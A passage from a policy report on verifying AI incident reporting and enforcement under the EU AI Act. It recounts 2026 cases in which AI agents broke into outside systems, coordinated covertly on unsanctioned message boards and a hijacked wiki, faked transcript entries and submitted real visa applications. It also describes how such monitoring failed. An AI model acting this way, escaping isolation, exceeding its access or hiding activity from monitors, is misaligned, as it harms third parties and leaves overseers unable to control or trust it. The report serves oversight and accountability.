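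| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

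The signatory must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days. Fortune (2026) presents the two-day and 15-day limits as part of Article 55, but a provider that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, has no fixed deadline that an outsider could check.

The Code's table includes cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not. A signatory can therefore have five days to report a breach that might not legally be a serious incident, unless it also caused one of the four listed harms.

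The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. To show that a report was late, a checker needs that date, and the best evidence of it is usually in the signatory's internal messages.

Officials can check whether a filed report is complete by comparing it with the template the Commission published in November 2025, and whether it is accurate by comparing it with the victim's records. To judge whether the response was adequate, they have to look at what the provider plans to change. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about their planned measures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, notes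 that the Commission also makes clear that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

### The incidents of 2026

| Event | Who made it public | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German-language wiki, spring | Outside researchers | News reports conflict |
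| OpenAI's agents use the software registry RubyGems, May | Outside researchers | No formal report by 18 September |
| Anthropic's models enter outside systems during cybersecurity tests | Anthropic | Anthropic told the Commission about the first cases, but it is unclear whether it filed formal reports |
| Anthropic's model submits visa applications, May and August | Anthropic | Not known |
| Google's model enters three companies' systems during a test | Google | Not known |

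#### Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

Ten days later, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before the incidents became public (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*). If the official meant before OpenAI's own announcement, OpenAI told the Commission by 21 July. This would meet the five-day deadline if OpenAI first connected its models with the break-in on or after 16 July. OpenAI also said its own security team had spotted the models'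 unusual activity, so a checker would want to know when that happened.

OpenAI's first public account was incomplete. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had also accessed four accounts on four other services, Quartz (2026) reported. The company said it had found no other activity on the scale or severity of the Hugging Face break-in. That statement did not rule out less severe events, and outsiders soon found two.

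#### The German wiki

In late August, researchers searching the internet for signs of AI misbehavior found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, according to Reuters. OpenAI's agents had been using the site to exchange messages that spring.

OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, after Reuters published the story. Satter, the Reuters reporter, wrote that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had acted in good faith, and that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so wouldn't have belonged in that incident report. OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident but the wiki episode as "misalignment", meaning unintended behaviour by a model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework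 within weeks*.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI reported the wiki episode to the AI Office. On 7 September, Reuters reported that Regnier had confirmed receiving a report on it but wouldn't say when it arrived. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026) and The Next Web repeated this. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, said OpenAI had not reported the episode. Euractiv linked to its earlier article about the Commission's "tick-box" warning, so it and Reuters may have understood the same remarks differently.

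The public can't settle this, because incident reports are confidential. If OpenAI filed a report on 6 September, the story was already out, so we would learn little from the filing about whether OpenAI reports incidents that aren't public. If officials had known for three weeks by then, and the episode was a serious incident, OpenAI would have missed even the Code's longest deadline.

#### RubyGems

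In September, independent security researchers published evidence that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the more serious claim.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not sent a formal report. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, describes this as a failure to submit a report that the Act required. The evidence doesn't establish that a report was required. If OpenAI's account is right, there was probably nothing to report. Even if the researchers are right, the duty to report would depend on whether the attempt caused serious harm.

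Euractiv noted that the Hugging Face incident seems to be the worst of OpenAI's known incidents, and suggested that the company may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. This would explain the pattern, but it was also the only incident that the victim had already made public. OpenAI may have reported it because it was serious, because the company could no longer keep it quiet, or both.

Fortune reported that, according to US Representative Pat Ryan, he and Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and OpenAI refused to answer.

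#### Anthropic and Google

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, states that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The Commission official's remark on 31 July shows that Anthropic had told the Commission about the cases known by then. It does not show whether Anthropic filed formal reports or what it did about the later cases.

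In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form had instead found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the government processed none of them and that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. An incomplete form from an AI model may look much like one from a careless applicant, so the episode might have stayed unknown without Anthropic's disclosure.

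Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, as Soares notes. It isn't publicly known whether Google reported this to the AI Office, and neither Google nor the Office has to announce a report.

### What METR could confirm about Hugging Face

The best outside evidence about any of these incidents comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026. For the investigation, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

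OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in its tests isolated from each other. The investigators found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 later joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

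METR's access improved during its investigation. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out in a draft that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader rule. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, METR would have had to base its conclusions on the first set.

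To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. This is a good check of overall coverage, but it can easily miss rare activity. If 1% of the 70,000 messages came from agents the transcripts didn't cover, a random sample of 100 would contain none of those 700 messages about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

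The investigators also had to consider whether the agents had altered the records. Over 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, though the ones METR found were all small experiments and easy to spot. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed the message board in any important way, but couldn't rule it out. By 19 July, agents had gained control of part of the infrastructure that held the messages, and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until the next day.

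The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had deliberately misled it.

According to The Decoder, METR has argued that investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR got most of the transcripts and spoke with nine researchers. It couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and the agreed questions didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

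The dates were the most important limit for incident reporting. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern was out of scope. The investigators therefore had no mandate to look for the earlier wiki and RubyGems episodes. Yet several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. METR reported this in a footnote nine days before the wiki story broke.

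None of METR's seven questions concerned what OpenAI had told regulators, and METR didn't see OpenAI's own public report before it came out. METR stood by its conclusions, but disclosed that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. Any investigator who needs an invitation will have this worry to some degree.

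### Whether the duty covers unreleased models

The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* from OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. This matters because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a model before the provider places it on the market.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably fell outside the reporting duty because the duty applies to providers of models on the market. Companies run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release, so models would be exempt just when something is most likely to go wrong. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as ordinary flights.

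One reply is that at least one of the models had already been released. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Europe cannot defend itself with AI models it does not own* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties for it. Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents, but that may be enough, since the Act covers incidents to which a system leads "directly or indirectly". The argument wouldn't apply to an attack by the prototype alone.

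*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house.

The Commission's guidelines give Andrš's position some support. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include using it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A prototype that writes code for a commercial chatbot might therefore count. The case is weaker for a prototype that only takes tests, unless its escape affects people's rights, for example by exposing their personal data.

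Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four legal routes by which the Act could apply to models used only inside a company. Pistillo also examines the objections, and pays particular attention to a separate exception in Article 2(6) for scientific research and development. A company could try to use this exception by describing a model as a research prototype, even if the research was meant to improve its products.

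Another reply is that the exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and a model that has broken into another company is operating in the real world. But lawmakers presumably meant trials that a company sets up on purpose, and it is unclear whether an accidental escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for agents that leave a controlled environment.

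The Commission told MLex that internal use, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Lagodinsky said the Act would need an update if the exemption turned out to be as broad as critics fear.

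The Commission also told Soares that providers must assess and mitigate risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. This answer works for a model that the company later releases, but it doesn't clearly resolve the question of a prototype that never reaches the market, because critics argue that no obligations apply to such a model at any stage. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

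A checker who finds an unreported break-in may still be unable to establish a breach of the reporting obligation, because the provider can say that it knew about the event, considered the exemption and decided in good faith that it didn't have to report.

### When nobody can point to serious harm

The dispute about unreleased models might not matter in the German wiki case, because the episode didn't clearly cause any of the listed harms. The agents stole nothing, and The Next Web observed that no deadline clearly applies when a model does something nobody intended and no measurable harm follows.

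The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents classed the takeover as harm to property (*OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination*, 2026), and somebody presumably had to clean up thousands of edits. But the Act requires "serious" harm to property, and a largely dormant wiki full of strange messages may not qualify. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raised the same problem about high-risk systems, where the duty to report depends on whether an incident is serious and there is no uniform way to decide. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents was written for those systems and doesn't cover the duty on general-purpose models (summarised in Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*).

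If companies had to report everything, the AI Office could miss the reports that matter, since a large provider may see thousands of small oddities in a week of testing. But an incident that does little harm can still be worth reporting, because the amount of harm can depend on luck. Agents that take over a neglected wiki might have taken over a hospital's appointment system if they had come across it first, and a regulator would learn something useful from the wiki case before a more harmful one occurred.

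OpenAI said in September 2026 that the industry had no standard for disclosing this sort of behaviour. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had found no public information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI announced an internal framework in mid-September and disclosed several more cases of misalignment. Outsiders can compare such a framework with the company's later disclosures, but the company still decides which events meet the threshold for reporting.

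### Estimating how many reports are missing

If outsiders find incidents independently, the AI Office could estimate how many incidents nobody has reported by using the method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks.

Say companies report 12 incidents in a year and outsiders find 10, of which 4 also appear in the companies' reports. Companies then reported 4 of the 10 incidents that outsiders found, or 40%. If they reported 40% of all incidents, their 12 reports imply a total of 30:

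total ≈ reported × found by outsiders / in both sets = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Companies and outsiders together know of 18 incidents (12 + 10 − 4), so if the estimated total of 30 is right, another 12 would be unknown to both the AI Office and the public. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. One match fewer would raise it to 40, and one more would lower it to 24.

The bigger problem is that the method needs the two groups to discover incidents independently. Outsiders must be just as likely to find an incident that companies report as one they don't. This is rarely true, because a conspicuous incident is easier for everyone to notice and harder for a company to hide.

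For example, suppose there were really 60 incidents, 10 conspicuous and 50 quiet. Companies report 8 of the conspicuous ones and 4 of the quiet ones, and outsiders find 5 of each. Even if companies and outsiders work separately, their lists should share about 4 conspicuous incidents (8 × 5 / 10) and 0.4 quiet ones (4 × 5 / 50). The formula then gives 12 × 10 / 4.4, or about 27, less than half the true number.

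The estimate can also be wrong because each group reacts to the other. If a company files a report because a journalist has called, the match doesn't show that the company would have reported on its own. If this explains 2 of the 4 matches, removing those two from the companies' reports leaves 10 reports and 2 matches, and the estimate rises from 30 to 10 × 10 / 2 = 50. OpenAI's report on the wiki, if there was one, could be one of these, which is another reason the filing date matters.

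Researchers who look specifically for undisclosed incidents create the opposite error. They have little reason to rediscover incidents a company has already announced, so they find too few matches and the formula gives too high a total.

Someone also has to decide which entries describe the same event, which is difficult. The OECD's monitor had three entries on the wiki takeover. One dated it to spring 2024, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dated its start to May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combined it with the attack on Hugging Face. The monitor had generated these summaries with AI. A researcher who trusted the dates could count one event three times and would be unlikely to match any of the entries with a company's report about spring 2026.

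Only the AI Office could currently do the calculation, because outsiders don't know which incidents companies have reported. The office could let others try by publishing the date and a one-line description of each report, leaving out anything sensitive. Such a list would also have quickly settled the disagreement about the wiki.

### Making silence detectable

The people most likely to notice an incident are those whose systems a model has entered. Hugging Face detected a break-in and went to the police before it knew who was responsible. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face learned only the following week that the models involved were OpenAI's. A smaller company might never find out, and would record the event as an ordinary hack.

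The AI Office could help victims trace an attack by asking providers to search their records for the times and network addresses that victims report. A provider that reported no match would be making a statement to a regulator, which is riskier than silence because the Commission can fine providers for supplying incomplete information. Data protection authorities could also help, since an affected company may have to notify them when an intrusion exposes personal data. None of this helps if the victim doesn't notice the attack, as may happen with a dormant wiki that few people watch.

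Tracing also requires providers to still have the records. The Code requires signatories to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but an incident that nobody has recognised yet is recorded only in ordinary logs. The RubyGems activity took place in May and became public in September. Even an honest company could not have confirmed or refuted the researchers' claims if it deleted its test logs after 30 days.

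Keeping logs from internal tests for a year would have covered all the known cases, and should raise fewer privacy problems than keeping customers' conversations. The provider would need to store the logs where its agents can't change them. It could also send the AI Office a hash of each day's logs, so that officials could later check whether the logs had been changed. The hash wouldn't reveal a false entry that an agent made before the provider calculated it, so investigators would still want records from outside the provider, such as the victim's server logs.

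Logs are of little use if nobody knows where to look. According to Küsters, OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect the agents' message boards, and staff found them about two months later while investigating an unrelated outage. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported that Commission officials said in July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. Officials could also test these tools with unannounced trials, this time using a harmless simulated escape.

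Employees can reveal incidents that left no trace outside the company. Reuters based its account of the wiki partly on two people familiar with the episode, and OpenAI researchers told METR about the earlier message boards. Employees can report an incident through the Commission's whistleblower channel, but they may not know whether the company has already reported it, or may assume the legal team had a good reason not to.

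A regular declaration would make this easier. Every three months, each provider could tell the AI Office how many times its models had entered outside systems without permission, including cases it considered exempt or harmless. It could also show the figure to the staff who run its tests, so that anyone who had dealt with such a case would know that a figure of zero was false.

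## What the AI Office and independent auditors can establish

Unlike a researcher or journalist, the AI Office can fine a provider for ignoring an official request. It can also test a model itself and order the provider to change or withdraw it. The Office exercises these powers on behalf of the Commission, which has held them since 2 August 2026. Private auditors have no such powers and see only what a provider agrees to show them, but a well-placed auditor may see things an official wouldn't think to ask for.

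### Requesting information (Article 91)

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it had to write and any other information needed to assess its compliance. The request must state its purpose, specify what the provider should send, and set a deadline. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the Office can't judge whether providers meet any of their duties without reliable information. A provider that doesn't respond, or sends incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine.

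Officials can quickly check whether a document required by a transparency duty exists and is complete by requesting it. They can investigate its accuracy by demanding records that the provider didn't create for them, such as training logs and cloud bills. A provider can easily write a false number on a form, but it would struggle to forge six months of matching bills from another company.

For a safety duty, officials can demand the internal messages that show what the provider knew about an incident and when. They can also ask for every alert its monitoring raised in a particular month and check what staff did about each one.

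The provider's staff choose which documents to send, though. If they leave out an awkward message, officials may notice only if another document mentions it or an employee tells them. Articles 91 to 93 don't let officials search a company's offices, which the Commission can do in competition cases.

Officials also have to ask broad enough questions. OpenAI considered its agents' takeover of a German wiki unrelated to their break-in at Hugging Face, so it could have answered a narrow question about the break-in without mentioning the wiki. It would have been harder to leave out the wiki if officials had asked for a list of every outside system that OpenAI's models entered without permission that year.

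### Testing the model (Article 92)

The AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API (a connection for other software) or other technical means, including source code.

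Under the Commission's draft procedural rules, access could include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify it, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. For each request, the Commission would have to specify the components it wanted and how the provider should make them available.

Legal access can settle disagreements that outside researchers can't. Suppose a provider reports that its model solved 12% of 200 hacking tasks, and a researcher gets 24%. The provider can reply that the researcher tested a different version or gave the model better tools. The AI Office can ask for the version the provider tested, along with its software and settings, and run the same tasks. If the Office also gets 24%, the provider will need to explain the difference, because chance alone would produce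 a gap that large less than once in 500 times.

If officials can modify the model, they can also remove its safeguards and fine-tune it to bring out a dangerous ability. Success would prove that the ability exists, but failure would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, as it is for any evaluator.

An evaluation can only partly check compliance with transparency duties, because the weights don't reveal how much data the provider used or where it came from. The source code may help, since training software often names the datasets it loads. If the code loads a collection of pirated books that the public summary doesn't mention, the provider could still say that it never ran that part, but it would have to show the logs.

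Testing a model also reveals little about whether someone could steal it. To judge that risk, officials would need access to the infrastructure, where they could check who has permission to copy the weights and whether the provider has recorded every copy.

### Demanding changes (Article 93)

Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its documentation and copyright duties, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also require measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can therefore demand a missing training data summary without evaluating the model, but the number of evaluations the AI Office can carry out limits how many orders it can give to strengthen a model's safeguards.

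An order from the Commission can make later checks much easier, though it isn't evidence by itself. Officials and the provider could argue for a year about whether the company's security is "adequate", but if the Commission orders the company to require two people to approve every copy of the weights from 1 March, an official can check the records on 2 March. The provider can also offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

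Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier mentioned the strongest of these measures on 11 September 2026, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports him saying that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Anyone in the EU could try to use a closed model to check whether its provider had withdrawn it. A recall would work badly for a model with public weights, because the provider can't delete other people's copies.

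### Fines (Article 101)

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. If that company could save €50 million by neglecting a duty, even the maximum fine would deter it only if it thought it had more than a one in six chance of paying. This calculation excludes any harm to its reputation.

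The Commission must show that the provider broke a rule intentionally or negligently. This is fairly easy if the provider published no summary or didn't answer a request. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing an information request, so it doesn't need to prove that the provider was hiding another breach.

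It is much harder to show that a company negligently failed to assess a risk. The Commission has to establish what a careful provider would have done with the methods available at the time, and the company's experts will say it did exactly that. The AI Office may therefore know that a model is unsafe long before it can win a case against the company.

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, sets the Commission's procedures for evaluations and fines. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page says it entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers took effect. The regulation covers how the Commission selects independent experts, opens and closes proceedings, and protects confidential information. A provider can see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings.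 The regulation also sets limitation periods, so the Commission can't wait indefinitely to act on a breach. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that the rules create no new duties for providers.

These safeguards slow down a case, but they should make its result more reliable. If a software bug leads officials to misread an evaluation, the provider can point this out before the Commission decides.

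### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 people. The two figures may count slightly different groups.

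Suppose 12 companies each release five models with systemic risk in a year. Forty people working on nothing else could then spend eight person-months on each model. That is enough time to read a Model Report carefully and ask good questions, but not to do many full evaluations, particularly as the same people also have to read incident reports, answer complaints and check whether companies kept earlier promises. METR's investigation at OpenAI took three people six days on site and covered only one incident.

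The AI Office can get help. In August, the European Commission announced that the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser to support its work on model testing. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Office's parent department at the Commission, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model. Hiring independent experts for an evaluation would also help, but someone in the Office has to know enough to choose them and understand their results.

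In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and two other civil society groups argued that the most demanding duties still depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament among the letter's supporters. This capacity matters even if the Office rarely runs its own tests, because a provider is more likely to report a score honestly if it thinks somebody might check.

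### The first requests

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Each was titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, thought the title made the requests sound simpler than they were. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described two sets of questions. The AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. It had contacted those that hadn't published a training data summary or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright.

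The other set went to some developers of the most advanced models. The questions covered how they prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they gave external evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Virkkunen said some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

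If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, and after that the company risks a fine for staying silent, Euractiv reported.

The copyright questions should be easier to follow up, since anyone can see whether a summary has appeared. Yet more than three months later, AI Accountability Lab's preliminary list of missing summaries still included 46 models. The lab was tracking more models than in August, so the list doesn't show that companies ignored the AI Office, but sending a request didn't solve the problem quickly.

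#### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic received them

Virkkunen didn't name any recipients in August. In October, she told the German news agency dpa that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Euronews reported two days later that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their models had broken into other organisations' systems. These reports could suggest that the two companies had just received their first requests.

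More likely, there were two rounds. In speeches on 9 and 14 October, Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same topics as the August questions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) connects the speeches with the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the October reports seem mostly to have revealed who had received the August questions.

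The Commission then asked both companies for more information. Uuk, summarising an article by the news outlet Rapporteur, calls this "additional information", which implies an earlier request. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the questions about the break-ins to October, citing Bloomberg.

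Some evidence points against this reading. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent formal requests because it found those documents insufficient, according to Euronews. They might therefore have been among the providers that Virkkunen said didn't need a request in August. But it would be odd to leave out the two companies with the best-known incidents of the summer and then say the requests went to the providers of the most advanced models.

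By 6 December, both companies had replied and the Commission was assessing their answers. Stanciuc reported that Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January, and thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies may answer that the Act exempts research on models that aren't yet on the market, so the Commission could establish every fact about the break-ins and still lose the legal argument.

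### Complaints, whistleblowers and expert alerts

The AI Office can't ask about events it doesn't know about, so it has opened three channels for tips. It promises to keep the tips confidential.

Anyone can use the Complaint Tool, but the European Commission says it covers providers of AI systems that the Office supervises. A chatbot made by the company that developed its underlying model is such a system. The duty to publish a training data summary concerns the model rather than the system, so the tool may not be the right place to complain about a missing summary. A newspaper could still send the Office its server logs, which the Office could use to frame a request.

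Article 89 of the Act gives downstream developers their own channel for complaints about model providers. A complaint must describe the facts and identify the rule the developer thinks the provider broke. Developers are well placed to report that a provider sent no documentation or that a model can't do what the documentation describes. But a company whose whole product runs on one model may hesitate to damage its relationship with the supplier. Confidentiality may not help much if only three customers could have noticed the problem.

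The Whistleblower Tool is for people who work with a provider. They can report things that no test or document would reveal, such as a manager who told staff to leave a bad result out of the Model Report. A message alone doesn't prove this happened, but officials can learn from it which document to ask for. If the provider then leaves that document out of its answer, the Office will know it is missing. However, many of the people who know most about these models work in San Francisco, where they may find it hard to rely on EU protection against dismissal.

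#### The scientific panel

Under the Act, a panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk although the provider hasn't said so. The Office can respond by evaluating the model without first showing that the provider's answers were insufficient.

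An alert is evidence that a group of experts found a suspicion reasonable, but the AI Office still has to find out whether they are right. Alerts could be particularly useful for models near the compute threshold. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that performs as well as rivals trained with five times as many, a panel member might well doubt the figure. The provider may have found a more efficient method, but the Office would have a good reason to ask for the logs.

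Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that, in July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before it could enforce the rules. But it announced the panel's appointment only on 1 June 2026, ten months into that year (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

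The panel has 60 members with two-year terms, and most work at universities. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models escaping control, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI that improves AI. The page also has the members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can check for ties to the companies.

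### Four levels of audit

Private auditors could do some of the checking that the AI Office has no time for. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent auditors to use confidential information to verify what leading developers say about safety and security. The audits would cover the whole company, including its internal use of models, how it protects information and how it makes safety decisions. An auditor who tests only the public product could miss a dangerous model that the company never released.

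Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's result, since a superficial audit can end in a reassuring letter just as a thorough one can.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold up | Yes, the best current practice |
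| AAL-2 | More confidential information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | The same, with more confidence | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect a company that is trying to deceive the auditor | That the company isn't hiding anything important | Not yet |

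A provider might say that it tests every model for dangerous biological knowledge before using it internally. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the test results for one model and repeat some of the tests. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview staff and compare the tests with records of which models the provider used. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out the possibility that the provider had kept a model out of those records. This might require an independent account of what all the provider's chips were doing, and nobody can yet produce one for a large developer.

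Deep access doesn't guarantee high assurance. METR's investigation at OpenAI probably falls between the two lowest levels of assurance, because OpenAI chose which transcripts and dates METR could examine.

Even under AAL-2, a determined company could still mislead an auditor. A company that lies to the AI Office can be fined, while an auditor who suspects a lie may only be able to refuse to sign. But auditors can spend months inside one company and follow up whatever looks odd, whereas an official has to state the purpose of each request.

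Audit results also go out of date. An auditor might approve a model's filters in March, and the provider might loosen them in April after customers complain. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold and to withdraw the findings when those conditions change. They suggest combining periodic reviews, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of things that change quickly.

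Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations would benefit if audits became common. That isn't a reason to dismiss the proposal, because the people who have tried to audit these companies know best what goes wrong.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again next year. There are only a few large AI developers, so an auditor that gives one of them a failing audit might lose a fifth of its income.

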